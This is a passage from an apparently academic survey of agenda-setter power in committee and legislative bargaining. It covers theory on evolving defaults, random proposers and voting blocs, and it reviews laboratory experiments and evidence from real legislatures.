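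Suppose the last division was 0.70 for legislator 1, 0.30 for legislator 2 and nothing for legislator 3. If legislator 1 or 2 proposes, she asks for the whole dollar, and legislator 3 votes yes. Legislator 3 gets nothing this period either way, but the new default lets her keep more if she proposes next. When two legislators have nothing under the default, any proposer can take the whole dollar with the vote of a legislator who has nothing. Under the old division, legislator 3 could have kept only 0.70 as the next proposer, because she would have had to give legislator 2 0.30 for her vote.

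In each period, there is a two-thirds chance that legislator 1 or 2 proposes and the group reaches this extreme pattern. An earlier draft, *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001), calculates that reaching the pattern takes at most two and a half periods on average from any starting point. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* reports a similar equilibrium for larger committees, in which the proposer takes the entire dollar in every period after the first two.

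No legislator is a permanent dictator here, since each has the same chance of proposing next year. Over many years they would receive about the same amount, but each year's division is as unequal as possible, which would serve a district badly if it needed money every year.

### Drawing proposers at random

Random selection works better when the decision concerns a single issue. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2026) recommend using the amendment procedure for a fixed number of rounds and drawing a new proposer from the whole group for each round. They assume that each member has an ideal point on a line and a loss equal to the squared distance between that point and the policy.

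As in the one-round model, the last proposer has more freedom the further the default is from the median, and none if the default is at the median. But here nobody knows in advance which side of the median the proposer will be on.

Suppose ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 100, there are two rounds, the default is 90, and the first proposer's ideal is 70. If she proposes 70 and it passes, the last proposer can choose anything from 30 to 70, so the final policy will vary around an average of 50. Her expected squared-distance loss is about 693, of which 400 comes from the average being 20 away from her ideal and about 293 from the variation. If she proposes 50, it will pass and stay in place, and her loss will be 400.

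The same calculation applies to every member in this example, including those at 0 and 100. Whatever they propose, the final policy will be 50 on average, so the best they can do is remove the uncertainty. The group therefore gets the median policy in two rounds from any default.

This can fail when ideals are lopsided. Suppose the share of members with ideals below x is (x/100)³, so that ideals cluster toward 100, with a median of about 79 and a mean of 75. If the default is 0, a member whose ideal is 0 loses about 6,300 by proposing the median. If she leaves the default alone, the last proposer can choose their own ideal, and her expected loss is 6,000. The variation in outcomes still hurts her, but the average outcome is closer to her ideal than the median is.

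In this case, members with ideals below about 35, who make up about 4 percent of the group, would propose their own ideals, and only if the default was also below 35. So even from an extreme default, the group gets the median policy with a probability of about 96 percent in two rounds and 99.8 percent in three. Gersbach and Valkanova show that two rounds are always enough if either the default or the first proposer is not extreme in this sense. For any distribution that meets their conditions, the probability is above 96.8 percent with six rounds.

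If proposers behave this way, myopic and sophisticated voters choose the same winner in each round, so only the proposers have to look ahead. Proposers must also know how members' ideals are distributed, and they must dislike risk. If members minded each extra point of distance equally, the result would hold only when the mean and the median were the same. The proofs also assume a group so large that one person's ideal reveals nothing about the median, so they apply only approximately to a committee of nine.

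The restriction to one issue with single-peaked preferences matters most. In that case, early proposers offer the median because no later proposer can move the policy away from it. Most decisions about several issues or about money have no such policy, so random selection decides who benefits without making the outcome more moderate. Bernheim and colleagues note that if each member of a large group proposes once, in a random order that nobody knows in advance, the last proposer still almost always passes her own project and no others. Random proposers therefore protect a group best on a single issue, where a single setter was already weakest because she gained nothing from extra rounds.

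### Choosing whether to propose or vote

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, suggests a procedure with only one vote. Each member decides whether to apply to make a proposal, and those who apply lose their right to vote. If only one member applies, the group adopts her proposal. If several apply, the other members vote between two of the applicants' proposals, chosen at random. The policy again lies on a line, and members know one another's ideal policies.

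With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member applies, and the group adopts her ideal. If a member to her left also applied, that member's proposal would lose to the median's. With an even number, the two middle members can apply, and a coin toss settles the tied vote between their ideals.

But an even number also allows worse equilibria. In Gersbach's example, four members have ideals at −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two extreme members apply and propose −4 and 4, the voter at −3 supports −4, the voter at 3 supports 4, and a coin toss decides. With squared losses, the member at −4 has an expected loss of 32. To win the vote outright, she would need to propose a policy just above 2, and her loss would be slightly more than 36. If she didn't apply, the policy would be 4 and her loss would be 64.

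The voter at −3 could apply to propose something more moderate, but then she couldn't vote. Only the voter at 3 would be left, so 4 would probably win, and the expected loss for the voter at −3 would rise from 25 to at least 32.7. Nobody gains by changing her plan, so the group can get stuck with an extreme policy.

Gersbach proposes adding an artificial voter with a randomly chosen ideal whenever the number of members is even. The group also votes on all the proposals, two at a time, until one is left. With an odd number of members, the only equilibrium is the one in which the median member alone applies to propose. The solution doesn't cover the case where the artificial voter is itself the median, which happens in the example if its ideal falls between −3 and 3, because the rules don't allow it to propose.

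### An opening for interest groups

Even a committee that no agenda setter can manipulate may be open to other kinds of influence. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) study a committee that chooses a policy in each period and learns about policies by trying them. If there is a Condorcet winner in every situation that might arise, the order of voting never matters. They prove that, in that case, an interest group is never worse off for pushing its policy through early.

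Suppose the committee, left alone, would choose policy B in the first period and policy A in the next two. An interest group that favors A gets the committee to choose it in the first period instead. Disappointing results may then turn the committee against A. But B was the Condorcet winner at the start, so a majority still prefers it to every other untried policy, and the second choice must be A or B. If it is B, the committee will have tried each policy once, as it would have without the group, so it will choose A in the third period. The group gets A at least twice in either case.

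If there were no Condorcet winner, the committee might choose policy C because of a bad experience with A, and learn something that led it away from A again. The interest group would then get its policy only once, and would have done better to stay out.

The theorem is about whether influence can backfire. It does not show that interest groups succeed more often, or that they obtain worse policies than a setter would. Interest groups can still succeed in a committee open to agenda manipulation, but their success is less predictable. The result is also relevant to random proposers, because the single-peaked preferences that make random proposers work also guarantee a Condorcet winner.

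### Voters who act together

Voters could also resist the setter by forming a bloc, without changing who may propose. Suppose a majority agrees on one ranking of the policies and can commit to voting by it. The majority relation then matches the bloc's ranking, so it contains no cycles. In the first round, the setter can get her favorite of the policies the bloc prefers to the default. Further rounds give her no more than this single take-it-or-leave-it proposal does, because any policy the bloc prefers to the new default is one it also preferred to the old default, and she could already have proposed it. The bloc never gets a policy it ranks below the initial default.

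In the four-policy example, with z as the initial default, voters 2 and 3 could limit the setter to y by agreeing to vote according to voter 3's ranking. But once y was the default in the last round, voter 2 would want to leave the bloc, because the setter would propose x and voters 1 and 2 could pass it.

Voters dividing money face a similar temptation to break an agreement. When the three voters hold $0.50, $0.30 and $0.20, voters 1 and 2 could agree to reject any proposal that reduces either one's share. If they both kept to this, the setter could take only voter 3's $0.20. But in the last round she could offer $0.51 to voter 1 and $0.21 to voter 3, and keep $0.28. Voter 1 would gain a cent by breaking the agreement and accepting.

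Shared interests do not always protect a bloc. Bernheim and colleagues also analyze parties whose members all want the same project. If one party has a majority and any of its members can propose, it gets its project alone. If no party has a majority, the last proposer's party usually gets its project and the other parties help pay for it.

Some parliamentary parties may be able to bind their members. In *Strategic Opposition and Government Cohesion in Westminster Democracies*, Dewan and Spirling use a version of the setter model in which members of parliament can commit to how they will vote. They use it to explain why government and opposition each vote together at Westminster, which they argue similar preferences can't account for. But the setter and voters in Ali and colleagues' model make no such commitments, and how far the setter could break up a bloc with imperfect discipline remains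 an open question.

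## What experiments and legislatures show

Ali and colleagues conclude that the setter is "effectively a dictator" when there are enough rounds and the problem is manipulable. This requires voters to reason backward correctly, expect one another to do the same, and accept very unequal results when refusing would gain them nothing. Experimenters have tested parts of this, mostly with groups of three or five students, and proposers usually get much less than theory predicts.

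### The same bargain in one, two or three rounds

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on backward reasoning. In its experiment, three students divided a prize by majority vote. One of them proposed a division, and the game ended if at least two voted for it. Otherwise there was another proposal, up to three in total. In the main three-round version, everyone knew one round ahead who would propose next, and nobody got anything if all three proposals failed.

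Under the theory of predictable proposers, the first proposer should take the whole prize, because a voter who won't propose next can expect nothing if she refuses. Such a voter is the weak partner, the one who would get less than the other potential partner if the proposal failed.

The researchers then shortened the game by replacing its last rounds with roughly the payoffs those rounds should produce. In the two-round game, a player who never proposes receives 90 percent of the prize if both proposals fail, and the other two receive 5 percent each. In the one-round game, one voter receives 90 percent if the proposal fails, and the proposer and the other voter receive 5 percent each. The three games are nearly the same for a player who reasons backward from the last round.

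The two games look different, though. In the one-round game, the weak partner is obviously the voter with the 5 percent fallback. In the two-round game, it is the player with 90 percent, because the second proposer would keep 95 percent, give the first proposer 5 percent, and leave that player with nothing.

The students came from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California at Irvine. Caltech students average 795 on the mathematics SAT, against 675 at Irvine. Each group played the same game 15 or 20 times with changing partners. The table shows the first proposer's share as a percentage of the prize in the second half of the games, when the students had some practice.

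| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Caltech, accepted proposals | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Irvine, accepted proposals | 61 | 50 | 43 |
| Caltech, offers to the weak partner alone | 77 | 69 | just over 50 |
| Irvine, offers to the weak partner alone | 70 | 56 | just over 50 |

The last two rows include rejected offers and cover only proposers who chose the partner theory recommends. Even these proposers asked for less as the number of rounds rose. At Caltech, 62 percent of their offers in the three-round game were equal splits between the proposer and her partner, compared with 9 percent in the one-round game.

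Proposers also had more trouble finding the weak partner. When Caltech proposers included just one partner, they never chose the wrong one in the one-round game, but they did so 12 percent of the time with two rounds and 25 percent with three. At Irvine, the figures were 1, 66 and 46 percent. Irvine students did worse than chance in the two-round game, presumably because they took a 90 percent fallback as a sign of strength.

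Knowing more about the next proposer made no visible difference to the first proposer's share. In theory, the first proposer in the three-round game should keep 67 percent if nobody knows who comes next. If the players can rule out one person, she should keep 92 percent when that person is a voter and 54 percent when she is the one ruled out. If they know exactly who comes next, she should keep everything. Students at Irvine played all these versions, and the first proposer's average share was between 41 and 44 percent in each.

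### Why proposers offered equal splits

Agranov and colleagues estimated how a voter's decision depended on her share, her bargaining strength and the inequality of the proposal. After accounting for a voter's own share, they found that voters cared about equality in the three-round games but showed no sign of doing so in the one-round games. A general liking for fairness is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Their estimates can also be used to calculate how likely a weak partner was to accept a given offer when the third player received nothing.

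| Offer to the weak partner | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech, a quarter of the prize | 84% | 64% | 12% |
| Caltech, half of the prize | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| Irvine, a quarter of the prize | 86% | 30% | 2% |
| Irvine, half of the prize | 99% | 86% | 76% |

In theory, weak partners in the three-round game should accept almost any offer, but hardly any would accept a quarter. Irvine voters in that game were no more likely to accept when their position was theoretically weak than when it was strong.

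Proposers were therefore sensible to be generous. Given how people actually voted, the most profitable proposal at Caltech would have kept 76 percent for the proposer with one round, 69 percent with two and 53 percent with three. At Irvine, the figures were 73, 59 and 51 percent, close to what proposers asked for when they made offers to the weak partner alone. A first proposer who was not also next in line would have earned only 40 to 80 percent of the best possible payoff by asking for everything, as theory recommends in most of these games.

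In the researchers' account, complexity makes proposers unsure what others will accept. Suppose a proposer thinks her partner's minimum is equally likely to be any share of the prize, from zero to all of it. An offer of s then passes with probability s and leaves her 1 − s. If she gets nothing after a rejection, she expects s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. If she instead expects to get d after a rejection, her best offer is (1 − d)/2. For example, if d is 20 percent, she would offer 40 percent and keep 60.

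Uncertainty also reduces how much the proposer loses by including everyone. If the two voters' minimums are independent, an equal three-way split has a 5/9 chance of winning at least one vote, so the proposer expects about 0.19 of the prize, compared with 0.25 from an equal split with one partner. A mild preference for fairness could outweigh that difference, and equal three-way splits were common at Irvine in the three-round game.

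The shift toward equality is clear in the data, but complexity may not be its only cause. The fallback shares also changed, from 90, 5 and 5 percent in the shorter games to zero for everyone in the three-round game. Players with the same fallback look alike, which may make an equal split seem more natural. Extra rounds also don't always lead to more equal results. In a 1985 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, which Agranov and colleagues discuss, two people bargained over a shrinking sum, and the outcomes were less equal with two rounds than with one.

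### Voters who look only part of the way ahead

These games also differ from the amendment procedure in that the right to propose can pass to someone else after a rejection, and the first proposal to pass ends the process. The first proposer can take everything only if the weak partner understands that the next proposer would exclude her. A permanent setter with an evolving default depends less on her voters' foresight. In the four-policy game, she gets from z to w in three rounds whether all the voters are myopic or all are sophisticated.

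The setter also succeeds if all voters look the same limited number of rounds ahead. Suppose the default is p and each voter looks k rounds past the current one, as if voting ended there. The setter proposes φ(p), her favorite improvement on p. Voters expect φᵏ⁺¹(p) if the proposal passes and φᵏ(p) if it fails. The first outcome is the setter's favorite improvement on the second, so a majority votes yes whenever the two differ. Voting is myopic when k is zero and sophisticated when k covers all the remaining rounds.

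Voters with unequal foresight are more of a problem for the setter. The experiment suggests that unequal foresight is also more realistic, since the two groups of students differed in how well they recognized their own bargaining strength. In the four-policy game, a myopic voter 1 limited the setter to y. The next table adds the cases in which only voter 2 or only voter 3 is myopic, again with three rounds starting from z and with everyone else aware of that voter's myopia.

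| Myopic voter | Final policy | Setter's ranking of it | Myopic voter's ranking of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | w | first | |
| Voter 1 | y | third | last |
| Voter 2 | w | first | last |
| Voter 3 | x | second | last |

If voter 3 is myopic, she votes against x in the second round because she likes it less than y. Voter 2 also votes against x because w would follow if it passed. The default remains y until the last round, when voters 1 and 2 replace it with x. Voter 3 ends up with the policy she tried to block. With foresight, she would have gotten w, which she likes better.

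If voter 2 is myopic, the setter needs only two rounds. She first proposes x against z. Voter 2 votes for x because it is her first choice, and voter 1 votes for x because she sees that w will come next. Limited foresight can therefore keep the setter from getting her favorite policy or help her get it sooner, and in this example the myopic voter always ends up with her last choice.

Voters' reluctance to accept unequal outcomes is a more serious problem for the setter, especially when the decision is about money. To take a whole dollar in three rounds, she needs votes from people who will end up with nothing. The Irvine voters rarely accepted even a quarter of the prize in the three-round game. They were comparing that quarter with an uncertain future in which they might get to propose, a chance that voters facing a permanent setter don't have. Unless that difference changes voters' behavior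 a great deal, the prediction that the setter takes everything looks doubtful for real people.

### One member who controls the amendments

An older experiment comes closer to the amendment procedure with a single setter. In Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, committees of five business students at the University of Chicago chose a point on a map. Each member had an ideal point and earned less the farther the group's choice was from it. The members' ideal points were:

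- Member 1: (30, 52)
- Member 2: (39, 68)
- Member 3: (62, 109)
- Member 4: (165, 32)
- Member 5: (25, 72)

Member 2's ideal point was a Condorcet winner. Each committee started with a motion at (200, 150) and could amend it until a majority decided to stop and vote on the result. If the committee adopted nothing, the outcome was (−200, −200), far from every member's ideal point. In some committees any member could propose amendments, while in others only the convener, a member who also had a vote, could do so.

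The students earned points toward their course grade instead of money. Each competed against students who held the same position on other committees, as in duplicate bridge, so members of the same committee could all do well.

| Who could propose amendments | Committees | Average distance of outcome from the Condorcet winner | Distance from the Condorcet winner to the convener's ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
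| Anyone | 7 | about 2 | |
| Member 3 | 5 | about 10 | 47 |
| Member 4 | 8 | about 50 | 131 |

Control over amendments clearly mattered when member 4 had it. Her committees chose points such as (85, 65) and (104, 60), well to her side of the Condorcet winner, although one committee chose the Condorcet winner itself. The effect was much smaller when member 3 was the convener.

Kormendi and Plott predicted that the outcome would lie on the straight line between the Condorcet winner and the convener's ideal. The points on that line are the unimprovable policies, because no majority that includes the convener would agree to move from any of them. On average, outcomes were within about 6 units of the line for both conveners, which supports the idea that such a process stops at unimprovable policies.

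But the setter theory also predicts where on the line the outcome should fall, and that prediction fits poorly. All five members preferred either convener's ideal point to (−200, −200), so a setter making one take-it-or-leave-it proposal should have obtained exactly what she wanted. Member 4 got only a little over a third of the way. Free discussion may have helped the others resist, since a majority also had to agree to end the debate. It made the experiment more like a real committee but a less exact test of the theory. The experiment also had a Condorcet winner, so it can't show whether a setter could use a majority cycle to reach her favorite policy.

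Other early work found strong agenda effects in some settings. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's decision about which aircraft to offer its members. Preliminary meetings had left a few hundred possible fleets, and the club had to choose one at a single meeting. The study concluded that controlling the agenda alone could determine a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew how wide this range was.

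The cost of making decisions may narrow it. *Equilibrium Results in Committee Settings* (1987) argues that even small costs can make outcomes stable when a group votes on a sequence of proposals. This matters most for a setter who relies on many small steps. In the earlier example with three issues, she got only 0.11 to 0.17 units closer to her ideal in each of the first three rounds. If each vote had cost her the equivalent of 0.2 units, she would have lost more than she gained in each of those rounds.

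Members may respond to how the setter behaves as well as to what she proposes. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) designed an experiment in which a committee votes on bills one at a time, and each bill benefits only one member. Selfish members would never pass any of them, but members who return favors could trade votes. The setter could exploit this reciprocity, but it could also hurt her if members who dislike agenda manipulation refuse to help her.

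People may not always object, however. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, report experiments in which a designer could steer a group toward the designer's preferences by choosing its subcommittees, chairs and voting rules, yet the participants thought the procedure was fair. A procedure that favors someone may be harder to notice than an unequal division of a prize.

### Testing an evolving default

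None of the experiments above combines a permanent setter, a default that changes after each successful proposal, and a known last round. Other researchers have studied evolving defaults in the laboratory, beginning with Battaglini and Palfrey in 2012, but in their experiments a group repeatedly divides a budget, and each division takes effect.

*Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* combines a theory of repeated bargaining with experiments. One legislator can veto any change, and each year's division stays in force until the group replaces it. The theory predicts that the legislator with the veto will eventually get almost everything, whatever the initial division. This takes longer if the legislators are more patient or if she has less control over proposals. Her veto gives her some of the power that a setter gets from exclusive control of proposals, so the results can't show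 how much proposal power achieves alone.

The four-policy game would make a sharper test because it predicts individual votes as well as the final policy. In the first of three rounds, for example, voter 1 should support y against z only if voters are sophisticated, while voter 2 should do so only if voters are myopic. An experimenter who recorded only the final policy could not tell whether the setter had succeeded because voters looked ahead or because they did not.

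Experimenters could test another central prediction by comparing a game that ends after three rounds with one that has no known end. If voters reason as the theory assumes, the first game should end at w and the second at y.

### Setters whom the voters can replace

The theory assumes the setter keeps the position, but committee members can often remove their chair. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020), in *Persistence of power*, studied what happens when members have this power. They had 105 New York University students, in groups of three, repeatedly divide a budget of 200 tokens, with a 70 percent chance of another budget after each one. If a proposal failed, the budget shrank by a fifth and the computer drew a new setter at random. Students could exchange messages before each proposal.

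In one version, the computer also drew the setter at random for every new budget. In the other, the group voted after each budget on whether to keep her. If players ignore the past, this vote should make no difference, because the two voters would always dismiss the setter, each hoping to take her place. Whoever was setter would keep 147 tokens and give 53 to one partner.

The students behaved very differently. When they could keep the setter, they kept the same one for all four budgets in 92 percent of cases. The first setter earned an average of 355 tokens over the four budgets, compared with 265 when the position rotated at random. But a setter who kept the position and took the predicted 147 tokens each time would have earned 588.

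Setters stayed in power partly by treating their supporters well. When a setter left one player out of each of two consecutive budgets, she kept the same partner 90 percent of the time and usually gave that partner the same share. About 42 percent of budgets gave something to all three players. Most of the others went to two players, often in equal shares, and the third could get nothing for a long time.

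These students rewarded and punished one another for past behavior, which fits Dahm and Glazer's idea that a setter can win votes now with benefits later. Their behavior also shows that voters can form lasting agreements, which the basic theory of the setter rules out, though here the agreement was usually between the setter and one voter. The two voters could have removed the setter by acting together but seldom did.

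*Persistence of Power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman 2016), an earlier version of the study, included a third rule, under which a setter who passed a budget automatically kept her position, much as a government that passes its budget in a parliamentary system stays in office. Setters held on to power under this rule too. In all these versions, an accepted budget had no effect on the next default, so the results are more about how setters keep their position than how they use repeated amendment.

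### Setters and voters in real legislatures

Setters in the US Congress also tend to keep their jobs. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman count 63 changes of Speaker in the House of Representatives between 1789 and their 2020 paper. At most 25 of these could have happened because a Speaker lost their own party's support. The Senate's appropriations committee had had only 35 chairs since its creation in 1867. A model with a permanent setter is therefore reasonable for many legislative sessions, but long service does not show that a chair gets the policies she wants, since members may keep her because she delivers the policies they want.

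The number of votes in a legislature is a poor measure of a setter's opportunities. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, count 1,030 votes to amend or approve bills in a single two-year Congress. Many of these votes were on amendments to the same bill, which together count as one round in the setter model.

Evidence on whether legislators look ahead is mixed. Among the studies that Bredereck and colleagues cite, Enelow and Koehler found that members of Congress sometimes vote strategically, and Rasch found that members of the Norwegian parliament very rarely gained by voting against their true preferences. The House vote on school aid in the 1950s had the outcome that myopic voting would produce.

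Rasch's finding doesn't show that Norwegian legislators lack foresight. If a Condorcet winner is on the ballot, for example, sophisticated voters may have little reason to vote differently from myopic ones. But the setter's path from z to w requires some voters to support policies they dislike, so if this kind of agenda control were common under the amendment procedure, legislative records should contain such votes.

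Bredereck and colleagues also used real ballots to test how often the order of voting could change the winner. They took voters' rankings of the alternatives and looked for an order in which a chosen alternative would win, under both the amendment and the successive procedure. Successful agenda control was very rare. Changing the result by adding strategic voters was also hard. On average, it required a group more than half the size of the original electorate.

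Finding the right order was computationally easy. For the amendment procedure, with n voters and m alternatives, their method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to nm² + m³, which a computer can handle easily even for large elections. But if some rankings are incomplete, deciding whether an alternative could still win under either procedure is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A setter who doesn't know all her voters' preferences may therefore find it hard to work out which alternatives could win.

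When voters rank every option, agenda control is rare, probably because most sets of real ballots produce a Condorcet winner, so the order of voting hardly matters under the amendment procedure. If nearly all groups have such a winner, a setter has few majority cycles at the top to exploit. This is a problem for the theory when a group chooses from a short, familiar list.

The computation is weaker evidence about a setter who decides what goes on the list. It assumes that voters are myopic, that the agenda is fixed, and that every alternative comes to a vote. The first assumption matters little if there is a Condorcet winner, since sophisticated voters would choose it too. The other two matter a great deal. On the line from 0 to 100, they would imply that agenda control is impossible, but the setter could get her ideal of 80 by keeping the Condorcet winner off the ballot.

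A legislature's agenda setter can also add new issues or payments. Rankings of a few existing alternatives can't show whether a majority would support these additions.
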